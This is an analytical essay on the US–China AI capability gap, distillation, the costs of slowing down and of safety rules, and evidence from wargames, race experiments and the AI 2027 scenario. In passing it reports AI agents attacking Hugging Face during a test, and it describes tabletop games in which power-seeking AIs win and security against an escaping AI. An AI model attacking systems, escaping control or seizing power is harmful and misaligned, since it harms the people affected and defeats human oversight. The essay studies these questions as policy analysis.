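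The gap between US and Chinese models moved in both directions during 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* puts the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could widen to nine months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on a widely used index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change to the index had lowered Chinese scores slightly.

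These estimates depend on release dates. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure and estimates the actual gap at about nine months.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the usual measure of the gap looks backwards, at how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. How long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level depends on what chips, staff and money it will have. A follower that is seven months behind today could need a year to reach that level if it loses access to chips.

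### What China gains by following

In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another cyclist to face less wind and keep up with less effort. ChinaTalk uses the term for a follower's gains from the leader's work, whether through copied outputs, published ideas, cheaper data or theft.

Distillation is the best-documented form. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A follower can skip much of that work by training its own model on the solutions the leader's model found. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

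CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that the gains can also spread, because once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can distil from the Chinese one. Followers can also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell training data and practice tasks for much less a few months after the leading companies buy them.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead over China from about 13 months to about 6.5. That is close to the gap that Epoch AI measured. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP gets the 13 months from this difference and from how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past.

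Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, which fits these figures, since two doublings are worth 6.5 months. Aschenbrenner's growth rates give a similar result. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, their combined effect doubles about every 3.8 months.

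### The price of using less computing power

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of Forethought, among others, have described ways the United States could slow down. ChinaTalk analyzed how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI, comparing limits on what goes into AI development with longer delays before release.

One way to limit inputs is to restrict computing power. Halving America's computing power would shorten the 13-month lead by 3.25 months, but the effect on the actual gap depends on whether copying always saves China 6.5 months or closes half of whatever lead the Americans get from their extra computing power.

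| US computing power | Lead from computing power alone | Gap if copying always saves 6.5 months | Gap if copying recovers half the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved (8 times) | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Quartered (4 times) | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is more plausible, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. In that case, the United States would lose about seven weeks of its lead if it gave up half its computing power. ChinaTalk, without this calculation, similarly suggests that limits on inputs would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

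This is the loss from a single cut. If the United States also stopped adding chips while China continued, it would lose up to another 3.25 months of its lead each time China doubled its computing power. Forethought's idea, to freeze the supply of chips while software improves slowly, avoids this problem only if China freezes its supply too.

The effect of a limit on automated research is harder to estimate. If AI research can sustain its own acceleration, a country that gives up automated research while its rival continues could fall behind very quickly. If it can't, the limit might set the country back less than halving the chips would. IFP's figures are based on the past relationship between computing power and capability, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

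The figures do change the earlier calculation of how much extra time the United States can spend. If China continues at full speed, it draws level once that extra time equals the American lead, which is about seven months. But copying can help China draw level without helping it get ahead. If American progress stopped completely, China could keep copying the models already on sale and might match them in about seven months. To go further, it would need its own discoveries and computing power, and on IFP's figures it would take about 13 months to reach the American level without copying. The United States could therefore stop for about 13 months before China overtook it, though it would have no lead for the last six.

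Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, apparently sees the same limit. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his company's AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original.

### The price of holding models back

American companies could also continue building at full speed but test their models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. But the delay would give Chinese developers less to copy.

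Suppose companies now release a model two months after finishing it, and a new rule makes them wait six months longer. The effect depends on how much China needs American models.

| | Gap with America's best internal models | Gap with America's best models on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 9 months | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, if China doesn't need to copy | 9 months | 1 month |
| Six-month delay, if China can no longer benefit from copying | About 13 months | About 5 months |

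In either case, Chinese models would look closer to American ones than they do now, even if China had really fallen further behind. Officials who judged the race by products on sale might panic and abandon the policy just as it was working.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about sales than the table suggests. It argues that a six-month delay might also set Chinese companies back about six months, which would leave the visible gap unchanged, and that probably not all the revenue American companies lost would go to Chinese ones.

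Delayed releases protect the lead better than limits on computing power, but they do less for safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a later release date wouldn't have prevented the attack. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Rivals would also know less about each other's progress, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. A government worried mainly about misuse by customers might reasonably choose delays, but one worried about automated research would need limits on what companies do internally.

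### What safety rules would cost

David Sacks has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month matters. Alexander estimates that the safety laws under serious discussion would shorten that lead by far less than a month. These laws mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous capabilities, report what they find and protect whistleblowers.

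He started with the budgets of two organisations that already run such tests, and guessed that a large developer might spend $25 million on them. That is about a thousandth of his low estimate of the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking.

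A tenfold American advantage in computing power would then fall to about 9.8-fold. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so the lead would shrink by three to six days. By the same conversion, selling China enough chips to reduce the advantage to twofold would shrink the lead by 8 to 17 months. He therefore finds it strange that Sacks and others oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip exports.

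The comparison is persuasive for the laws Alexander describes. Stricter rules could cause much longer delays. If ten rules each raised training costs by 10 percent, training would become 2.6 times as expensive, and the delay would be five to ten months. Time spent waiting also counts, apart from any added expense. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, longer than his estimate for all these laws together.

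Alexander also thinks some safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. Better security against an escaping AI also makes theft harder, and chip tracking would help stop smuggling.

### Where the estimates could be wrong

IFP had little evidence for estimating the value of copying. It relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model, which may be a poor guide to how much a company gains from distilling a rival's model. Alexander's figures also imply that doubling computing power is worth 3.6 to 7.2 months, up to about twice IFP's figure.

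ChinaTalk's adjustments are hard to reconcile with IFP's total of 13 months. ChinaTalk estimates that the true gap is about nine months and that drafting in all its forms is worth more than 6.5 months, which would put an unaided China at least 15 months behind. If both ChinaTalk and IFP are right, American companies must have some advantage besides computing power, such as better researchers or algorithms.

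Copying is also getting harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese developers can still buy access through resellers and learn from coding sessions, where a model's actions remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden.

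There is some sign that the defences work. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, missed a November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on protections against distillation. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation.

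If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown will do less to slow China. With no copying, the lead might reach 13 months. Halving American computing power would then shorten it by the full 3.25 months instead of about 1.6, but it would still be longer than it is today.

Chip controls, such as November's restrictions on renting chips abroad, have a similar effect. Rented computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP figures reported in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If China lost all its rented chips, IFP's 13-month figure would grow by about six weeks. If it lost the smuggled ones too, the figure would grow to nearly 16 months.

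Some companies would suffer more than this average suggests. Moonshot rents much of its computing power, and the Business Times' sources say the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles of chips to fall back on.

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A 16-month lead would meet that goal, but if copying still recovered half of it, the real gap would be only about eight months. On these estimates, stopping distillation would do more to produce the lead Anthropic wants than stopping smuggling and foreign rentals.

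China could also learn to do without American help. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that Chinese companies use distilled data mainly to give a model a starting point, and get the large gains from their own reinforcement learning afterwards. They prefer distillation because it is cheap, but they could hire Chinese experts to write training data instead. If Beren is right, the estimate of 6.5 months is too high, and China would lose less than ChinaTalk expects if American companies slowed down.

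Chinese-made chips would make a larger difference. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on this. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the new controls may speed up the move to Chinese chips and make it harder to reverse. The United States might therefore lose less by slowing down in the next year or two than later, when China depends on it less.

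### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei ties the length of any slowdown to the size of the American lead and wants to make that lead as large as possible first. Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks no lead will feel large enough while Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China. She examines several of these reasons. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without more advanced chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because both countries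 train their models largely on the same internet, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese.

She is probably right that none of these would let China overtake during a slowdown of a few months. They matter more over a decade, when China could build better chips and put its electricity to use. A government that wants to slow down could avoid endlessly seeking a larger lead by deciding in advance how many months it is willing to give up and what sign of Chinese progress would make it end the slowdown. It would need a reliable measure of that progress, one that covers unreleased models in both countries. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends extending the American lead, but also building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify and developing ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing power abroad.

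## What role-play, experiments and scenarios can show

Even a good measure of the American lead would not show whether a government would give up part of it or how a rival would respond. To look for clues, researchers have asked people to play governments, paid volunteers to play race games and written detailed scenarios of the future. How much weight each result deserves depends on how much of it came from the participants rather than from what the designer had already decided.

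### Role-play exercises

In a game called Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They choose what to research and which policies to follow, and facilitators work out the consequences. In an account of 43 games over four years, the facilitators reported that racing made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

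The facilitators are right to limit these conclusions to the simulated world, because 43 games under similar rules aren't 43 independent tests of how rivals behave. If the rules make theft easy, for example, cybersecurity will matter in every game. The facilitators also judged the players' moves and then reported the patterns, so their expectations could have influenced both. The games are better evidence for the narrower claim that people playing rivals try to negotiate when the rules let them, which the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot do.

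The AI Futures Project still runs tabletop exercises like those behind *AI 2027*. It hasn't published systematic results, but one participant has described two games with opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expect the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had those qualities, everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily.

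The participant attributes this outcome to China having little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, and neither its government nor its leading laboratory cared much about losing control. China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal. This fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader with little to fear from a race won't offer a pact.

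But each version is a single game, and luck played a part. The person playing the AIs draws the AIs' goals from a set that includes both aligned and misaligned ones, and in the second game the AIs wanted power. That game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. Another participant in these exercises wished the simulation depended less on quick rulings by an overworked game master. The first game is weak evidence that a pause is achievable, because its organisers assumed that the American government wanted one.

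Repeating an exercise can help distinguish a regular pattern from one group's quirks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a crisis scenario that RAND devised. In each run, participants acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response. Because the exercise is about handling an AI emergency, it provides little evidence on whether rivals would slow down together.

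The Canadian government has tried a different format. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, summarise a one-day workshop that the Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030:

- AI barely improves;
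- AI becomes powerful but stays below human level, and society becomes more vulnerable;
- two or more actors have superintelligence they can control;
- one actor has superintelligence it can control;
- nobody can control superintelligence.

Some of the resulting recommendations go further than pacing. One is that governments should prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Another is that the leading AI powers should negotiate arms-control agreements.

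This shows that people with security experience can take such measures seriously, but the scenarios did much to produce that result. The organisers picked them to bring out neglected risks and sent them to participants beforehand, and three of the five contain superintelligence. Someone who accepts for a day that uncontrollable superintelligence exists will want to prevent it. Their response isn't evidence that it is likely by 2030, or that China would agree to the measures.

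Cass-Beggs and da Mota say their findings are preliminary and that participants may not all agree with them. People who cite an exercise tend to leave out such qualifications. RAS-NSA's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, from a Canadian research network, cites the workshop as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. The workshop's main finding was that governments should prepare for a full range of futures, including that one.

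### A race game with real players

Experimenters have more control than wargame organisers. They can fix the rules, change one number and compare hundreds of players. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a simplified version of the race in Han's earlier evolutionary work. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished.

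Two anonymous players each run a company. In every round, both choose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time, then see what the other did. A safe move takes a company one step forward and an unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. Safety also costs money, so two safe players earn 1 point each in a round, while two unsafe players earn 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, every round has a 20 percent chance of being the last.

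The company that is ahead at the end gets 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each gets 50. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner that was unsafe half the time has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser never suffers a setback.

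| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe moves after round one | Players from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97 | 64.0 percent | 69 percent |
| 60 percent | 105 | 55.8 percent | 23 percent |
| 90 percent | 136 | 56.4 percent | 43 percent |

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They had expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and they had expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict their moves.

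Players were somewhat less safe when the maximum was 10 percent, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added that treatment after seeing the first results, and its players came from a different mix of countries. The differences between treatments are no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality and other characteristics.

The prize may explain why the danger made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe. A player who does the same ties and collects 59 points, while a player who makes one unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and collects 110.4. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99 points. An occasional unsafe move against a safe rival therefore raises the expected payoff considerably in every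 treatment. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, this is an extremely decisive race. Real competitors that can't turn a tiny lead into the whole prize have less reason to behave this way.

Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. For a player whose own last move was safe, the odds were about 1.9 times as high. In their pre-planned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So players probably copy each other, but some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

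The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, players who were behind were more likely to make an unsafe move, but this effect was barely significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Among players whose own last move was unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that those who are behind in a race take more risks, but too little to base a policy on.

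### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so this isn't an independent check of the first experiment. The researchers collected 60 player histories from each of seven models, across the same three levels of risk, and compared the first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

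| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| People | 56 percent |
| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human one, but similar averages can come from very different play. The researchers sorted the histories into groups and found 11 common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Claude Opus 5's histories all fell into two of these patterns, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none of the 11.

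It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

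Small changes in wording also affected the model's moves. In one test, the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the story of the race in several ways. The choice of story changed the model's moves by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe but had no effect when Q did, although the game was identical.

The effect of falling behind was just as fragile. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, with unsafe moves 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading. Pham and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the models and prompts they tested, which is a reason for caution about replacing wargame participants with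 language models.

Neither experiment reproduces a state's decision. A human player risks a few pounds and a model risks nothing, and each decides alone within minutes. Governments have advisers, allies and voters, and they can negotiate, inspect or threaten. Governments also don't know the exact chance of disaster, which the game gives its players.

A more serious problem for the debate about slowing down is that only the winner can suffer a setback in the experiment. In most race models, a catastrophe harms everyone, and fear of it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The experiment leaves this fear out. It also has no comparison group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful. Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits and suggest testing monitoring, binding commitments and a coordinated slowdown. An experiment with a shared catastrophe and a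 chance to make a deal would be much more useful for judging Amodei's plan or Plan A.

### What detail adds to a scenario

A written scenario has no participants to surprise its author, but a detailed one can show where a plan might fail. To describe a verified slowdown in detail, someone has to say where the chips go, who inspects them and what happens in the seventh year. Forethought could estimate how dangerous a collapse of Plan A would be because *AI 2040* gives figures for the growth of computing power, which a one-page proposal would not have included.

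Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 11 percent. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break in relations alone.

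An author can fairly defend a scenario as one example of many sequences that lead to the same result, if that result doesn't depend on the details. Losing control of AI, for instance, might happen with or without a theft of model weights. But a scenario's lesson about slowing down often depends on one choice. *AI 2027* has an ending for each choice its committee could make, and *AI 2040* assumes good American decisions. Readers can't learn how likely those choices are from either story, or from counting how many published scenarios end badly.

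Writing several scenarios side by side makes it harder to mistake one for a prediction. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) sought structured feedback from outside experts on its five scenarios and informally consulted existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. That is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it means that any agreement between CFG's scenarios and those projects isn't fully independent confirmation.

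A range of futures is also harder to prove wrong than a single one. In the "Plateau" scenario, CFG imagined that models in 2026 would still make basic reasoning errors and that American investment would stall. The year went differently, but this counts against only one of five scenarios, and CFG never claimed it was the likeliest. *AI 2027* ran a bigger risk of being wrong by attaching dates to a single story, which also makes its forecasts easier to check.

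### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The first major dispute was about the timeline model behind the story, which extended a trend in the length of the tasks AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about four. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 50 months in total. This version therefore predicts that AI will complete tasks of unlimited length within about four years, however short the tasks it can complete today.

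The blogger titotal attacked this assumption in a June 2025 essay, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He argued that Kokotajlo's team had little evidence for such a curve and that their forecast barely depended on how capable current AI was. He was largely right, because a forecast should change a good deal if its starting point is wrong by a factor of a thousand, and this version's forecast hardly changed. The team accepted some of the objections and afterwards replaced the model with one that gave later dates.

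A flawed model can still produce a fairly good forecast. Early in 2026, the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that progress on what they could measure had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and that most of their less numerical predictions were on track. They were grading themselves, but they did report that progress was slower than they had predicted.

*AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of that speed, it would take about 49 months and arrive in the spring of 2029. This estimate is rough because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over the research, so a small early delay could grow or shrink later. In April 2026 the authors moved their forecasts somewhat earlier again. *AI 2040* still puts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody slows down.

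The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was much closer than a forecast that progress would stop. The Chinese lag it depicts for mid-2026 also falls within the range that the UK's AI Security Institute found that July.

The political parts of *AI 2027* have been tested much less, and the early signs are worse. In the story, China's government has begun to merge the country's AI research by mid-2026, but as far as outsiders can tell, it hasn't begun to do so in reality. *AI 2027* also puts one American company clearly ahead, whereas several have actually stayed close together. The AI Futures Project explored that possibility only in a later scenario.

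The most important decision for the case for slowing down is whether to stop on worrying but inconclusive evidence, and it hasn't come up yet. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short and followed undisputed incidents, so they don't show what a committee like the one in the story would do.

The forecasters' record on AI capabilities gives little reason to trust their predictions about governments. They could forecast capabilities by extending trends measured on dozens of models, but there is no such trend for how governments behave when superintelligence is close. The two kinds of error also have very different consequences, because being two years out on the technology only delays the same decision by two years, while a wrong prediction of the committee's vote leaves readers prepared for the wrong outcome.
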